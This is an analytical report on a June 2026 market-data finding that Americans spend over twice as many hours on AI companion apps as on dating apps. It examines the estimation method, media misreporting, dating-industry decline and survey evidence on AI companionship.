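# Time spent on AI companion apps and dating apps in the United States: the June 2026 report and the evidence on mental health

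## What the June 2026 report compared

On 16 June 2026, the market-data firm Sensor Tower released its *State of AI 2026 Report*, which found that Americans spend more than twice as many hours on AI companion apps as on dating apps. The trade site DatingNews gave the totals for the first quarter of 2026 as 705 million hours on companion apps and 280 million on dating apps. AI companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer an ongoing friendship, role-play or romance with an artificial character. The comparison excludes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which Sensor Tower counts separately as AI assistants. A week after the release, the general press had reported the finding alongside psychologists' warnings about relationships with AI.

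Sensor Tower estimates how many people download and use each app, how long they spend in it and how much they pay. It sells those estimates to businesses, and its press release for the report gives the number of customers as more than 2,500 enterprises (Sensor Tower, 2026). The dating comparison was a minor item for these customers. The press release opens with worldwide time on all generative AI apps, which the firm expected to reach 36 billion hours in the first half of 2026, then covers ChatGPT's billionth monthly user and shopping. It does not mention companions or dating. Neither does the firm's own summary of the report, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which highlights ChatGPT's rivals, AI in shopping, and AI as a place to advertise. The report is market research on where attention and money go, not a study of how users feel.

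### The kinds of app

Sensor Tower sorts apps other than games into nearly 200 classes. Its January survey of the whole app market, *State of Mobile 2026* (2026), counts AI companions separately from AI assistants, a much larger class. Assistants ranked among the ten largest classes worldwide by hours of use in 2025. Companions ranked 23rd, though their hours had grown by 68 percent in a year.

Companies build and market companion apps for relationships that continue from one conversation to the next. According to Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024), a new user typically opens an account, gives personal details, including their age and what they want from the app, then designs and names an avatar. The user then exchanges text messages with the avatar and, in some apps, talks to it by voice or video. The character has a personality and a memory, and users can often adjust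 its voice or decide whether it may flirt. Most of the apps are free at first and charge a subscription for extras such as voice calls and generated images (Psychiatric Times, 2026).

People use companion apps for more than romance. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists romantic partner, friend, mentor and role-playing partner as roles a companion chatbot can play. On Character.AI, people talk with characters they can customise. Replika lets users choose a relationship status, and about half of its users had a romantic relationship with the chatbot in 2022. *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025* (Perez, 2026), which draws on Sensor Tower's data, names PolyBuzz and Character.AI as popular companion apps. The hours spent on companion apps therefore include a teenager's evening in a fantasy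 adventure with an invented character as well as someone's conversations with an AI husband.

People usually use an AI assistant for a purpose outside the conversation. They ask a question, hand over a work task or describe a symptom, and get an answer or a draft. They don't have to create a character first. But some people use ChatGPT for company, because assistants reply in a conversational tone and can recall earlier exchanges. Many assistants also do not steer away from emotional or intimate talk, according to the Congressional Research Service.

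The report compared AI companion apps with a category called "Dating and Social Discovery", which is broader than the headlines suggest. It includes dating apps such as Tinder, Hinge and Bumble, where people browse profiles, message those who return their interest and may go on to meet. It also includes apps for meeting new people more generally, such as Azar and Litmatch. Even a Sensor Tower list of leading US dating apps for the third quarter of 2025 includes OmeTV, a video-chat app, alongside Hinge. Some of the 280 million hours were therefore spent talking to strangers and had little to do with finding a partner. This does not weaken the headline, because counting dating apps alone would have made their total smaller and the gap wider.

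Sensor Tower classifies apps rather than individual conversations. It counts ChatGPT as an assistant, so someone who treats ChatGPT as a girlfriend adds nothing to the companion hours. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, defines "AI companion users" as people who have used large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, for social, emotional or personal purposes. That definition includes the person with the ChatGPT girlfriend, and it may include someone who once asked an assistant for advice after a quarrel. The Elon and Sensor Tower figures on "AI companions" therefore describe different populations and are not directly comparable.

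Lawmakers have had the same difficulty deciding what counts as a companion chatbot. The Congressional Research Service describes two bills before Congress. The CHAT Act defines a companion chatbot as software whose main purpose is to imitate emotional contact, whether as a friend, a companion or a therapist. The GUARD Act, in the version that a Senate committee reported, would cover a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship, for instance by repeatedly responding in ways that suggest affection for the user. ChatGPT probably falls outside the first definition, but whether it falls outside the second could depend on how it replies to a particular person. *The Chatbot Moment*, the Future of Privacy Forum's review of state and federal proposals, notes that a definition based on conversational ability may also cover assistants and tutoring tools, and that exemptions for such tools raise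 problems of interpretation because one chatbot often serves several purposes. Sensor Tower's rule of one class per app is cruder, but it makes clear what each total includes.

### How the wording changed

Lanzi (2026) reported the finding in the Argentine daily La Nación on 23 June, in *Los estadounidenses pasan más del doble de tiempo con asistentes virtuales*. The headline translates as "Americans spend more than twice as much time with virtual assistants as with dating apps". The subheading uses "AI chatbots", and the original term, "AI companions", appears only in the body of the article. Grupo de Diarios América (2026), an alliance of Latin American newspapers, republished the article on its website under the same headline.

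The slip is easy to make, because the Congressional Research Service lists "virtual assistant" among the names for chatbots of every sort and notes that the public has no clear picture of the difference between companions and general-purpose chatbots. But the phrase will make most readers think of ChatGPT or the voice assistant on their phone, and the headline is far off for those. Perez, also using Sensor Tower's estimates, put the US audience for AI assistants above 200 million at the end of 2025. Huang gives average use of about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT and 100 minutes for Gemini. If each of those 200 million people spent only 100 minutes a month, the total would be a billion hours in a quarter, more than three times the total for dating and social discovery. This estimate is rough, because Huang does not give her averages for the United States alone, but it shows that a comparison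 with assistants would have produced a different and larger ratio.

The confusion extends to the article's supporting evidence. Lanzi cites a Harvard Business Review article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top uses of generative AI, and research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that linked daily voice conversations with ChatGPT to greater loneliness. The first is about generative AI as a whole and the second is about an assistant. Both may be informative about people who turn to AI for company, but neither is specifically about the companion apps whose hours Sensor Tower added up.

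Dating Pro's newsletter *AI companions just passed dating apps, 2 to 1* also changes the unit, describing the ratio of hours as a ratio of "active use among Americans". Dating Pro sells software for dating sites, and the same issue advertises a kit for building AI girlfriends. In the app business, an active user is a person who opened the app in a given period, so readers could take both this phrase and the headline's "2 to 1" to mean that companion apps have twice as many users. Total hours can't show that, because they depend on both how many people use the apps and how long each person spends on them. Forty people who spend five hours each add up to twice as many hours as a hundred people who spend one hour each, so a small group of heavy users could account for the whole gap in Sensor Tower's figures. "Just passed" is also wrong, because on the figures DatingNews printed, companion apps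 were already well ahead in the first quarter of 2025.

DatingNews reported the hours correctly but took them as a sign that people would sooner talk to an undemanding AI than to another person. The two national totals don't show what individuals choose when they have both options, because the people using companion apps may not be the same people using dating apps.

### Sensor Tower's explanation

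Sensor Tower offered a reason for the gap, which both DatingNews and Lanzi repeated. A dating app can be "transactional" because a user who finds a partner no longer needs it and leaves. A companion app has no such natural end because it provides the relationship itself, which Sensor Tower described as "an ongoing relationship that keeps users online longer". Shah (2024), in *Dating Apps Struggle to Find a Match* on the firm's blog, had already named a successful connection, together with promotions, as a reason users drop out of dating apps.

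This is a plausible explanation of why the two kinds of app differ. It also implies that hours are a poor measure of how well a dating app works, which the coverage did not mention. People would spend very few hours on a dating app that found everyone a partner in a week, but a great many on a companion app that pleased them equally well.

Sensor Tower's explanation accounts less well for the change over time. Dating hours fell between early 2025 and early 2026, but a successful match ended a person's use of Tinder in both years. Unless matches had become more successful, something else must have reduced the total. The promise of an ongoing relationship also doesn't keep everyone who tries a companion app. DatingNews reports from Sensor Tower's data that dating apps keep more of their new users in the early period than companion apps do. The explanation is best treated as an analyst's hypothesis,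 since neither DatingNews nor Lanzi reports any test of it, such as asking people why they left one app or stayed with another.

The warnings in La Nación came from the psychiatrist Marian Rojas Estapé, whom Lanzi quoted from an earlier interview with the paper, and the psychologists Bárbara Ayub and Carolina Sánchez Agostini. They spoke about relationships with AI in general, especially what may happen to people who get used to a partner that makes no demands. None of them presented new clinical data or had examined the people whose hours Sensor Tower counted.

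The headline therefore combines a market estimate with a clinical concern. Whether the estimate bears on that concern depends on three questions. What do the hours measure, and how did Sensor Tower arrive at them? Are people giving up dating to spend time with an AI, or do the two totals mostly come from different people who want different things? Do people who spend long hours with an AI companion end up lonelier and in worse mental health, or does it help some of them?

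## How the hours were estimated and what they show

The public figures for quarterly hours come from news outlets that read them off a chart in Sensor Tower's report, so they are all rounded. DatingNews published the hours for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and other coverage of the chart gave the hours for the third quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | AI companion apps (hours) | Dating and social discovery apps (hours) | Ratio |
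|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about 580 million | about 330 million | 1.76 |
| Q3 2025 | about 715 million | just under 300 million | about 2.4 |
| Q1 2026 | about 705 million | about 280 million | about 2.5 |

In early 2025, people already spent 250 million more hours on companion apps than on dating apps. Over the next four quarters, hours on companion apps grew by 22 percent, while hours on dating apps fell by 15 percent.

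Either change alone would have raised the ratio to 2.1 in 2026, whether dating hours had stayed at 330 million or companion hours had stayed at 580 million. The rise can be divided fairly between the two changes using logarithms, because growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. Companion hours grew by a factor of 1.216, which has a natural logarithm of 0.195. The fall in dating hours raised the ratio by a factor of 330/280, or 1.179, which has a logarithm of 0.164. Companion growth therefore accounts for 0.195 out of 0.359, or 54 percent of the rise, and the decline of dating apps accounts for 46 percent.

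That split is approximate. If each of the four readings could be off by 10 million hours in either direction, the share due to companion growth could be anywhere from about 40 to 70 percent, so the figures support nothing more precise than "roughly half." The headline finding is much less sensitive to these errors, which would leave the 2026 ratio between 2.4 and 2.65.

All of the growth in companion hours came before the autumn of 2025. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, they fell from 715 to 705 million, a difference too small to read reliably from a chart. The ratio kept rising only because dating hours continued to fall. Two readings six months apart are weak evidence of a lasting plateau, especially as one covers the school holidays and Character.AI's restriction on minors in late 2025 may have lowered the other. But other Sensor Tower data also suggest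 a slowdown. EMARKETER's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming in 2025*, a market-research summary of Sensor Tower's January survey, reports that US companion time grew 40 percent in 2025, well above the 22 percent for the year to early 2026. Sensor Tower had already noted in the survey that momentum in companion downloads appeared to be slowing.

### How Sensor Tower estimates time

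Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all American phones and could measure time in apps far more directly, but they don't publish hours for each app. Sensor Tower estimates them from a panel, a group of people whose devices report what they use. Sensor Tower's *Responsibly Sourced Data* explains that panellists provide data in exchange for using the firm's free apps, and that the firm tells them what data they are giving. The software removes identifying details before any data leaves the phone.

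Sensor Tower's *Panel Privacy Policy* (2026) lists fourteen of these products. They include StayFree and ActionDash, which show people how long they spend on their phones, and Luna VPN, which routes a phone's internet traffic through its own servers. The screen-time trackers are the obvious source for the hours, because they time other apps. Sensor Tower acquired both trackers, and its co-founder Oliver Yeh praised StayFree's "secure and accurate mobile usage data" when he announced the purchase. Existing users could opt in or out of sharing anonymised figures with Sensor Tower.

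The panel covers millions of devices, a sample that Sensor Tower has to scale up to a national total. The firm has published little about how it does this. *Responsibly Sourced Data* says only that data scientists and algorithms "process and enrich" what the devices send. *高级用法洞察*, Sensor Tower's Chinese page for a product called Advanced Usage Insights, says that customers of that product see the panel's time, session and retention data without the "additional filtering" applied to the firm's other usage data. The *Data Usage Policy* of data.ai, an app-data company that Sensor Tower bought in 2024, describes data.ai's figures as the product of a proprietary statistical model and "not a survey or study".

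Sensor Tower can add up its estimates for individual apps to get a total for each class. The engagement figures in its January survey came from its Mobile App Insights platform, according to the method note in EMARKETER's *Social Media and Generative AI Apps Gained the Most Time Spent Globally* (2026). The June comparison uses the same class names and was presumably produced the same way. The hours are therefore modeled estimates, published without a margin of error.

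### How far to trust the panel

The fullest public criticism of this method is *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball. Its author tracked down the panel apps, installed several and asked who would use them. The post compares the method to estimating how much a country drinks by polling alcoholics, because the apps attract unusual users. StayFree and ActionDash advertise to people who want to break a phone addiction, and most other people have no reason to install them because iPhones and Android phones have free screen-time tools built in. A free ad-blocking VPN from a data company attracts a different but equally unusual group.

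The blog also found that the iPhone data was poor. Apple prevents apps from inspecting one another, so a game on the panel list can't detect whether its player also has Threads or Replika. StayFree has to ask for access to Apple's screen-time records, and in 2023 the author found the beta version of that feature slow and full of errors. It may have improved since, but Sensor Tower's January 2026 survey still gives age and gender breakdowns for the United States only for Android users, which suggests that Android supplies the richer data. Many Americans have iPhones, and if they use companion apps more or less than Android owners do, the total depends on how well the model accounts for the difference.

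An unusual panel would distort the hours more than the ratio. If panellists spend 30 percent longer than other people on every app, both totals are 30 percent too high but the ratio is unchanged. The ratio is wrong only if the panel overstates one class of app more than the other. The panel would have to overstate companion hours by about a quarter relative to dating hours for the true ratio to be two, and by a factor of two and a half for companion apps to have no lead. The larger error is hard to believe, but the smaller one is conceivable, since people struggling with their phone use might include unusually many heavy companion users, though nobody has shown that they do. Estimates of change over time are more reliable still if the panel keeps the same makeup, but the apps that supply it have changed since 2023, and new apps may bring in different people.

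Outsiders can't check Sensor Tower's estimates the way they can check a pollster's forecast against an election result. Daring Fireball's last objection is that no one can check them, but some of Sensor Tower's customers can. The company displays the logos of Bumble and Duolingo among its customers, and both know exactly how long people spend in their own apps, so they would notice if the estimates for those apps were wildly wrong. These checks are private, however, so the public can't tell whether a typical error is 5 percent or 40 percent.

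### What the totals leave out

Apart from any issues with the panel, the way apps are classified excludes a lot of AI companionship, and most of these exclusions make the companion total too small.

Websites are probably the largest omission. The time figures in Sensor Tower's January survey cover iPhone and Android apps, while a separate product measures web visits. If the June chart follows the same rule, as its reference to apps suggests, the 705 million hours exclude time spent talking to a Character.AI character in a laptop browser. For generative AI as a whole, the omission would be huge. Sensor Tower's June press release puts time on generative AI websites at about 23 billion hours worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, more than the roughly 18 billion hours per quarter that people were spending in the apps. The web may account for a smaller share of time on companion services than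 on ChatGPT, since people use ChatGPT at work. Dating services have websites too, so leaving out the web lowers both totals, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

It is also unclear how much of minors' use the estimate captures. A teenager's hour on Character.AI counts as companion use, but it is in the total only if the panel recorded it or the model accounted for it. Sensor Tower's age breakdowns for the United States start at 18. Daring Fireball reported that the site for installing the ad-blocking VPN on an iPhone asked for a year of birth and turned away anyone under 18. A child can get past this by typing an earlier year. Some minors are probably on the panel because they did so or because they use a parent's phone. If the estimate misses most minors, it understates companion hours much more than dating hours, because the main dating apps admit only adults.

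The hours for companion apps also leave out time spent with companions inside general-purpose apps. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has offered animated companion characters since the summer of 2025, including a flirtatious anime girl. Sensor Tower files Grok under AI assistants, so time with these characters counts as assistant time. Grok was the third most downloaded generative AI app in the United States in 2025, so this time may not be trivial. The same rule applies to social interactions with other general models such as ChatGPT. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27 percent of American adults who use the internet said they have social interactions with general models.

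The hours counted as dating also include time spent with AI features inside dating apps. DatingNews reports that about 80 dating apps added AI features in 2026, and it mentions gAI, the AI that Grindr has built into its service. Many of these features probably help users write a profile or choose a match, which hardly makes them companions, so this time probably offsets little of what the total misses elsewhere.

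### Checking the size of the figures

Averaged over the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, 705 million hours in a quarter is about 1.7 minutes a day per person, and the dating total is about 40 seconds. Most adults use neither kind of app, so these averages don't reflect a typical person's use, but they are useful for checking whether other published figures are plausible.

One such number is 6.7 billion hours, which has also appeared as Americans' time on companion apps and is nearly ten times what the other reports give. As a quarterly total, it would mean an average of more than 16 minutes a day for every adult in the country. If one adult in ten used these apps, each user would average two and three quarter hours a day. On the same assumption, 705 million hours would mean 17 minutes a day per user. Huang's monthly average for ChatGPT works out to seven minutes a day.

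The larger number is implausible for other reasons too. It would be 24 times the 280 million hours spent on dating apps, a ratio far too large to be reported as "more than twice". It would also mean that Americans using companion apps accounted for over a third of the time spent on generative AI apps worldwide. It is too large even for an annual total, because four quarters at the early 2026 rate add up to 2.8 billion hours. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since 0.67 billion would be close to the other readings of the chart.

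DatingNews's quarterly figures hold up, but it made a different mistake when it wrote that global time on AI companion apps had "more than doubled" in the first half of 2026. Sensor Tower's June press release uses almost the same words about generative AI apps of every kind. Sensor Tower expected time on those apps to rise from 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025 to 36 billion in the first half of 2026. DatingNews seems to have applied the growth of the whole market to companion apps, which are a small part of it. Time on companion apps grew by 68 percent worldwide in 2025, and if that growth had then sped up to more than 100 percent, the slowdown in the United States would be hard to explain.

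At the first quarter's rate, Americans would spend about 1.4 billion hours on companion apps in the first half of 2026, equal to 4 percent of the 36 billion hours that Sensor Tower expected for all generative AI apps worldwide. Companion apps' share of the world total must be higher than 4 percent, because that figure leaves out users in other countries, but assistants account for most of the remaining hours. Sensor Tower estimates that people spent 48 billion hours on generative AI apps in 2025, compared with nearly 2.5 trillion on social media.

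Companion apps have been taking up a smaller share of Americans' time with AI as the use of assistants grows. Companion time grew by 40 percent in 2025, while assistant time grew by 411 percent, according to figures EMARKETER took from Sensor Tower. The ratio of companion time to assistant time therefore fell by nearly three quarters in a year. The same firm's data can support one headline about companion apps outgrowing dating apps and another about companion apps falling behind ChatGPT. Neither would settle whether people are turning to AI for company more often, because some of the growth in assistant time may be companionship.

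### Hours, users and retention

The 705 million hours work out at about 470 million minutes a day. Five million people could have produced roughly that total by spending an hour and a half a day on companion apps, and so could 40 million people spending 12 minutes a day. Sensor Tower's total therefore doesn't show whether a small group uses the apps heavily or a large group uses them briefly, which would be very different situations to a psychologist.

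Retention, the share of new users who still open an app after a given number of days, gives some indication of which is closer. Sensor Tower lists it among the topics of the full report. DatingNews reported that dating apps have better early retention, but it gave no percentages and didn't specify how many days "early" covers. This at first seems inconsistent with the hours, since AI companion apps lose a larger share of their new users early on but take up more of Americans' time in total.

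The two findings are compatible if the people who stay with a companion app use it heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people install a dating app and 100 install a companion app. Twenty keep using the dating app for ten minutes a day, a total of 200 minutes. Only ten keep using the companion app, but for 50 minutes a day, a total of 500 minutes. The companion app then has half as many regular users but two and a half times the hours. A much larger number of newcomers who each stay briefly could produce the same totals, so retention alone can't show which explanation is right. Still, low retention makes it risky to assume that the 705 million hours are spread evenly over everyone who has ever tried an AI companion.

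DatingNews attributes the difference in retention to how much effort each app takes at the start. A new user of a dating app can begin swiping as soon as their profile is up, while building rapport with an AI character takes time. That may be part of the reason, but curiosity is at least as likely an explanation. Many people will install an AI girlfriend app to see what it is like and delete it the same evening, while someone who joins a dating app usually has a purpose that lasts longer than a day. The retention finding alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't cover the later period, when people start leaving dating apps because they have met someone.

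The hours show even less about why people use the apps. A screen-time tracker records which app is open and for how long, so an hour of role-play and an hour of romance count the same. Sensor Tower's closest evidence on motives is its search data. According to DatingNews, people who began a search with "AI" often followed it with words such as "girlfriend", "character" or "friend". These searches indicate what some people were looking for before they had used an app, but someone who searched for "character" could as easily have wanted a game as a romance.

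Time spent also doesn't measure wellbeing. Of two people who each spend an hour a day with a companion app, one may sleep better for it and the other may have stopped answering friends' messages. Sensor Tower's data don't include a measure of loneliness, so they can't show whether heavy users are lonelier than light users. Even a finding that they are would not establish whether the app made them lonely or they turned to the app because they were lonely.

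## Dating companies' records and the question of displacement

DatingNews took Sensor Tower's totals to mean that people are choosing AI over human company. Dating companies publish their own counts of users and subscribers, which show when the decline in dating apps began and which apps it has affected. This information helps in assessing whether AI companions could have caused the decline.

### The decline in the companies' accounts

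Worldwide downloads of dating apps peaked in 2019 and then fell for six years in a row, according to *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* (Sataua, 2026). Revenue fell for the first time in 2025, to about $6.07 billion, from the $6.18 billion that the trade site Business of Apps reported for 2024. In August 2025, *Global dating app revenues exceeded $6B* (Curry, 2025) still forecast growth of about 6 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

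The two best-known American dating companies have lost customers. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, had 13.3 million paying users in the second quarter of 2026, 6 percent fewer than a year earlier. Tinder's monthly users fell by 7 percent. Bumble's paying users fell by 16.4 percent to 3.2 million.

The third quarter was similar. Match Group had 13.8 million paying users, 5 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). Bumble's paying users fell 14 percent to 3.08 million and its revenue fell 15.9 percent, StockStory reported in *Bumble (NASDAQ:BMBL) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations* (2026). In October an investment firm agreed to buy Bumble for $1.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Dating-App Bumble für 1,3 Milliarden Dollar verkauft* (2026), and the company is set to leave the stock exchange.

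Tinder may be recovering, though. Its monthly users grew in September 2026 for the first time since February 2022, according to the investment bank Evercore's analysis of Sensor Tower data, reported in Traderzeitung's *Match Group am 52-Wochenhoch* (2026). That is only one month of growth, but the decline in daily users had already slowed from 4 percent in the second quarter to 1 percent in August.

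These records cover the whole world and don't measure time spent, while Sensor Tower's June comparison measured hours in the United States. Business of Apps counted more than 350 million users in 2024, of whom about 25 million, or 7 percent, paid. Someone who cancels a Tinder subscription but keeps swiping for free is no longer counted as a paying user, even if they spend just as much time on the app, so the number of monthly users is a better guide to whether people are leaving.

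### When the decline began and which apps it hit

AI companions can't have started the decline. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. By then, dating app downloads had been falling for more than two years and Tinder's monthly users had stopped growing. Replika is older, but its audience was far smaller than the one companion apps have now.

Companion apps could still have made an existing decline worse. If so, dating apps should have lost paying users faster as companion apps became popular, but Tinder's losses slowed. *Dating apps are trying to cure swiping fatigue with pickleball, trivia nights* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Tinder's paying users fell by 11.5 percent in the two years to the second quarter of 2026. They fell by 5 percent in the second year, which implies a fall of about 7 percent in the first. Bumble's losses grew for a time, reaching 21 percent in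 the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Dating Insights' *Bumble Reports High Q1, But Paying Users Drop 21%* (2026), but they have eased since. These figures are not conclusive, because improvements to the dating apps could have hidden growing losses to companion apps.

In the second quarter of 2026, Hinge's paying users rose by 17 percent, its monthly users by 13 percent and its revenue by 22 percent. If people were giving up on dating because AI was easier company, Hinge should have declined along with Tinder. Appfigures (2025), an app-data firm, found that most small dating apps built around closed communities were also growing.

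Hinge's growth is limited evidence. Some of it probably comes from new countries, since the app launched in Mexico in September 2025 and was due to expand to Brazil soon after. Hinge also did not pick up everyone who left Tinder, since Match Group as a whole lost about 850,000 paying users in the year to the second quarter, even counting Hinge's gains.

A narrower version of the displacement argument is also still possible. AI characters might replace the swiping that many people do on Tinder to pass the time, without affecting Hinge, which puts more weight on prompts and conversation. But this doesn't explain Bumble's losses well. Kathryn Coduto, who researches dating apps at Boston University, told Sataua that Hinge had "delivered on more of the promises that Bumble made", which suggests that the two apps appeal to people who want similar things. Yet Bumble has lost a larger share of its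 paying users than Tinder has.

### Other explanations

Researchers who study dating apps mostly point to fatigue. In Coduto's surveys and interviews, people burn out when matches never reply, or chat for weeks and then disappear without meeting. Liesel Sharabi of Arizona State University, who also advises the dating app Hily, blames an excess of choice that turns dating into "a game of quantity over quality". Users also contribute to the problem. In a 2024 study of 37 dating app users, Coduto and Jesse Fox found that people sent generic opening messages while dismissing matches who did the same.

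In a larger survey, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, 58 percent of nearly 9,000 respondents said they had deleted a dating app because it was "emotionally draining". This is weaker evidence, because the survey came from Clarity Check, which sells reverse lookups, and people who want to look up a stranger may have had worse experiences than most.

People who are tired of dating apps don't always quit, and they don't necessarily want an AI instead. For *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026), Marketplace interviewed Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago who stopped trusting dating profiles after a bad date with a man from Hinge. She calls herself "a big AI hater" and intends to keep using dating apps.

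In *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* (Umoh, 2026), Spencer Rascoff, the chief executive of both Tinder and Match Group, said that Tinder had lost its fit with users "because it hadn't innovated". As a new chief executive, he has reason to criticise what he inherited, but his explanation accounts for Hinge's growth, and for Tinder's recovery if it lasts.

Higher prices could also help explain the fall in subscribers. Dating companies have been earning more from each subscriber to make up for having fewer, and some people will have cancelled because of the cost. The table shows year-on-year changes for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures come from the companies' own releases, Match Group (2025) and Bumble, and the 2026 figures come from StockStory.

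| Company | Paying users, Q3 2025 | Revenue per paying user, Q3 2025 | Paying users, Q3 2026 | Revenue per paying user, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Group | −5% | +7% | −5% | +3% |
| Bumble | −16% | +6.9% | −14% | −2.2% |

If rising prices were the main cause, the losses should have eased considerably once revenue per user grew more slowly. Bumble's revenue per user went from rising to falling, yet the company still lost 14 percent of its paying users. Revenue per user is only a rough measure of price, since it also rises when people on the cheapest plans leave. Some people may also be reacting late to earlier price increases. But prices can't easily explain the fall in Tinder's monthly users, because the basic app is free.

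The cost of going out may matter more. Fortune reported in May 2026 that nearly half of US singles think dating is no longer worth the money, and that an average night out costs almost $200. That expense would discourage people from dating whether or not they met on an app.

Some young people are also looking for partners in person. Strava, an app for recording exercise, says participation in run clubs grew by 59 percent over two years, and Tinder and Bumble have begun to organise or advertise events. Tinder's chief product officer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that 71 percent of its Gen Z users in Los Angeles had visited the app's events feature since March 2026, compared with 63 percent of users aged 25 and over, though many of them may not have attended an event. Coduto thinks people are going to such events as well as swiping, not giving up the apps, so this trend probably explains only part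 of the decline.

The push towards meeting in person also makes hours an even poorer measure of how well dating apps work. Bumble now wants to offer "fewer, better" signals in place of fast swiping. The Dutch app Breeze shows each user a handful of profiles a day and has no chat before the date, so two people who match go straight to arranging one. If these designs work, people will spend less time on dating apps and go on more dates. Something similar may have begun at Tinder, where Rascoff says matches are up 14 percent on the year even though fewer people open the app each day. These changes are mostly too recent to explain the fall in hours up to early 2026, but they will affect any later comparison with companion apps.

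Finally, many young adults say they aren't ready for a relationship. In 2025 research by Match Group with the Kinsey Institute, 45 percent of Gen Z said this, although 86 percent wanted a lifelong partner. This reluctance could explain a decline only if it has grown, which a single survey can't show. Match Group also stands to benefit if people believe its missing customers are only waiting.

### The case for displacement

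None of these explanations rules out a role for AI. Some people who stop swiping out of fatigue may well turn to a companion app, and someone who feels unready for a relationship might find an AI partner appealing for that reason. In such cases, the important question is whether the person would have gone back to dating without the companion app.

Age gives the argument some support. Sataua describes Gen Z as driving the move away from swiping, and companion apps also draw a young audience. Two trends in the same age group are more likely to involve the same people than trends in different age groups. But Coduto says that younger people still tend to use dating apps the most.

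The two kinds of app also compete for the same free time. Someone lying in bed at night can swipe through profiles or continue a story with an AI character, but probably won't do both at once. "When you open an app, they want you to keep swiping," Coduto told Sataua of dating apps. But TikTok, games and television compete for that time too, and a companion app could be taking time from any of them.

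Sensor Tower's totals suggest that at most roughly 40 percent of the growth in time spent on companion apps came from dating apps. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, companion apps gained about 125 million hours and dating apps lost about 50 million, so the share would be 40 percent if every lost hour had gone to a companion app. It could be higher if dating hours would otherwise have grown, but after six years of falling downloads there is little reason to expect that. Judging from these totals alone, companion apps could have caused anywhere from none to all of the fall in dating hours.

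Spending less time on a dating app also does not necessarily mean spending less time with other people, because much of the time on these apps goes to looking at profiles. A user who talks to an AI companion instead of swiping for twenty minutes loses no human company if the swiping would not have led to any contact. The loss is real if the AI companion replaces a conversation that would have led to a date, even though that conversation may have taken only a few minutes.

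### What would show displacement

The most direct test of displacement would track the time the same people spent on every phone app, starting some months before they installed a companion app. Researchers could then see whether time on dating apps fell afterwards, and by how much.

They would also need a comparison group, because time on dating apps has been falling anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new companion users cut their time on dating apps from 60 minutes a week to 35. Over the same months, people of the same age and sex who started with the same dating habits but never installed a companion app go from 60 minutes to 50. The companion users would probably have cut 10 of the 25 minutes without the companion app, so it might explain the other 15.

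If someone's time on dating apps was already dropping sharply in the weeks before they installed a companion app, they had probably given up on dating first and found the AI later. Major life events can also mislead, because they can change the use of both apps at once. After a break-up, a person may install a dating app and a companion app in the same week, which would make the two seem to go together, and a person who meets a partner may delete both.

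Phone records would still leave some doubt about cause, since people choose when to try a companion. An experiment could reduce that doubt by asking a randomly chosen half of a group of companion users to stop for a month. If they returned to dating apps more than the other half did, the companion had been taking the place of dating. Researchers would also have to ask about dates and time with friends, because app records don't show these.

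The dating companies can't run the phone-record test with their own data. Match Group can tell when someone stops opening Tinder, but not what they open instead. Sensor Tower is better able to run the test because its panel covers many apps on the same phone. It could check how many companion app users also have a dating app, and whether they use it less after installing the companion app. But neither DatingNews nor Lanzi cites a study that followed individual users from one kind of app to the other.

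## Surveys of who uses AI for companionship

Pollsters have asked Americans whether and why they use AI for companionship, which Sensor Tower's data on hours can't show. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who reported some kind of relationship with an AI ranged from 1 to 54 percent. Much of that variation comes from how the pollsters worded their questions and whom they asked.

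### Adults

The most careful estimate comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. Forty-nine percent said they use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". When asked whether they ever use chatbots for various purposes, 8 percent of these users said yes to "for companionship" and 20 percent to "for emotional support or advice", or 4 and 10 percent of all adults. Many more use chatbots to search for information (42 percent of adults) or for fun (25 percent). Pew also asked half the sample about Character.AI by name, and 3 percent said they use it.

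Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports these answers as percentages of all adults in each age group.

| Use | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Companionship | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Using AI for companionship is about as common among people in their thirties and forties as among those in their twenties. Character.AI seems to attract younger users, but that difference is less certain. Only 723 respondents were under 30, and about half of them were asked the question, so the true figure for that group could be from about 4 to 10 percent.

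Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, so people can't volunteer for it. The margin of error for the whole sample is 1.6 percentage points, but the cumulative response rate, which counts refusals and dropouts at every stage, was only 3 percent. Pew adjusts its results for age, education, religion and other traits, but it can't adjust for loneliness, and lonely people may be more or less willing than others to join a panel.

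The order of the questions may also have caused Pew to miss some people who use only companion apps. Someone who talks only to a Replika partner might not think of it as a chatbot "like ChatGPT". If they answered no to the first question, Pew never asked them about companionship.

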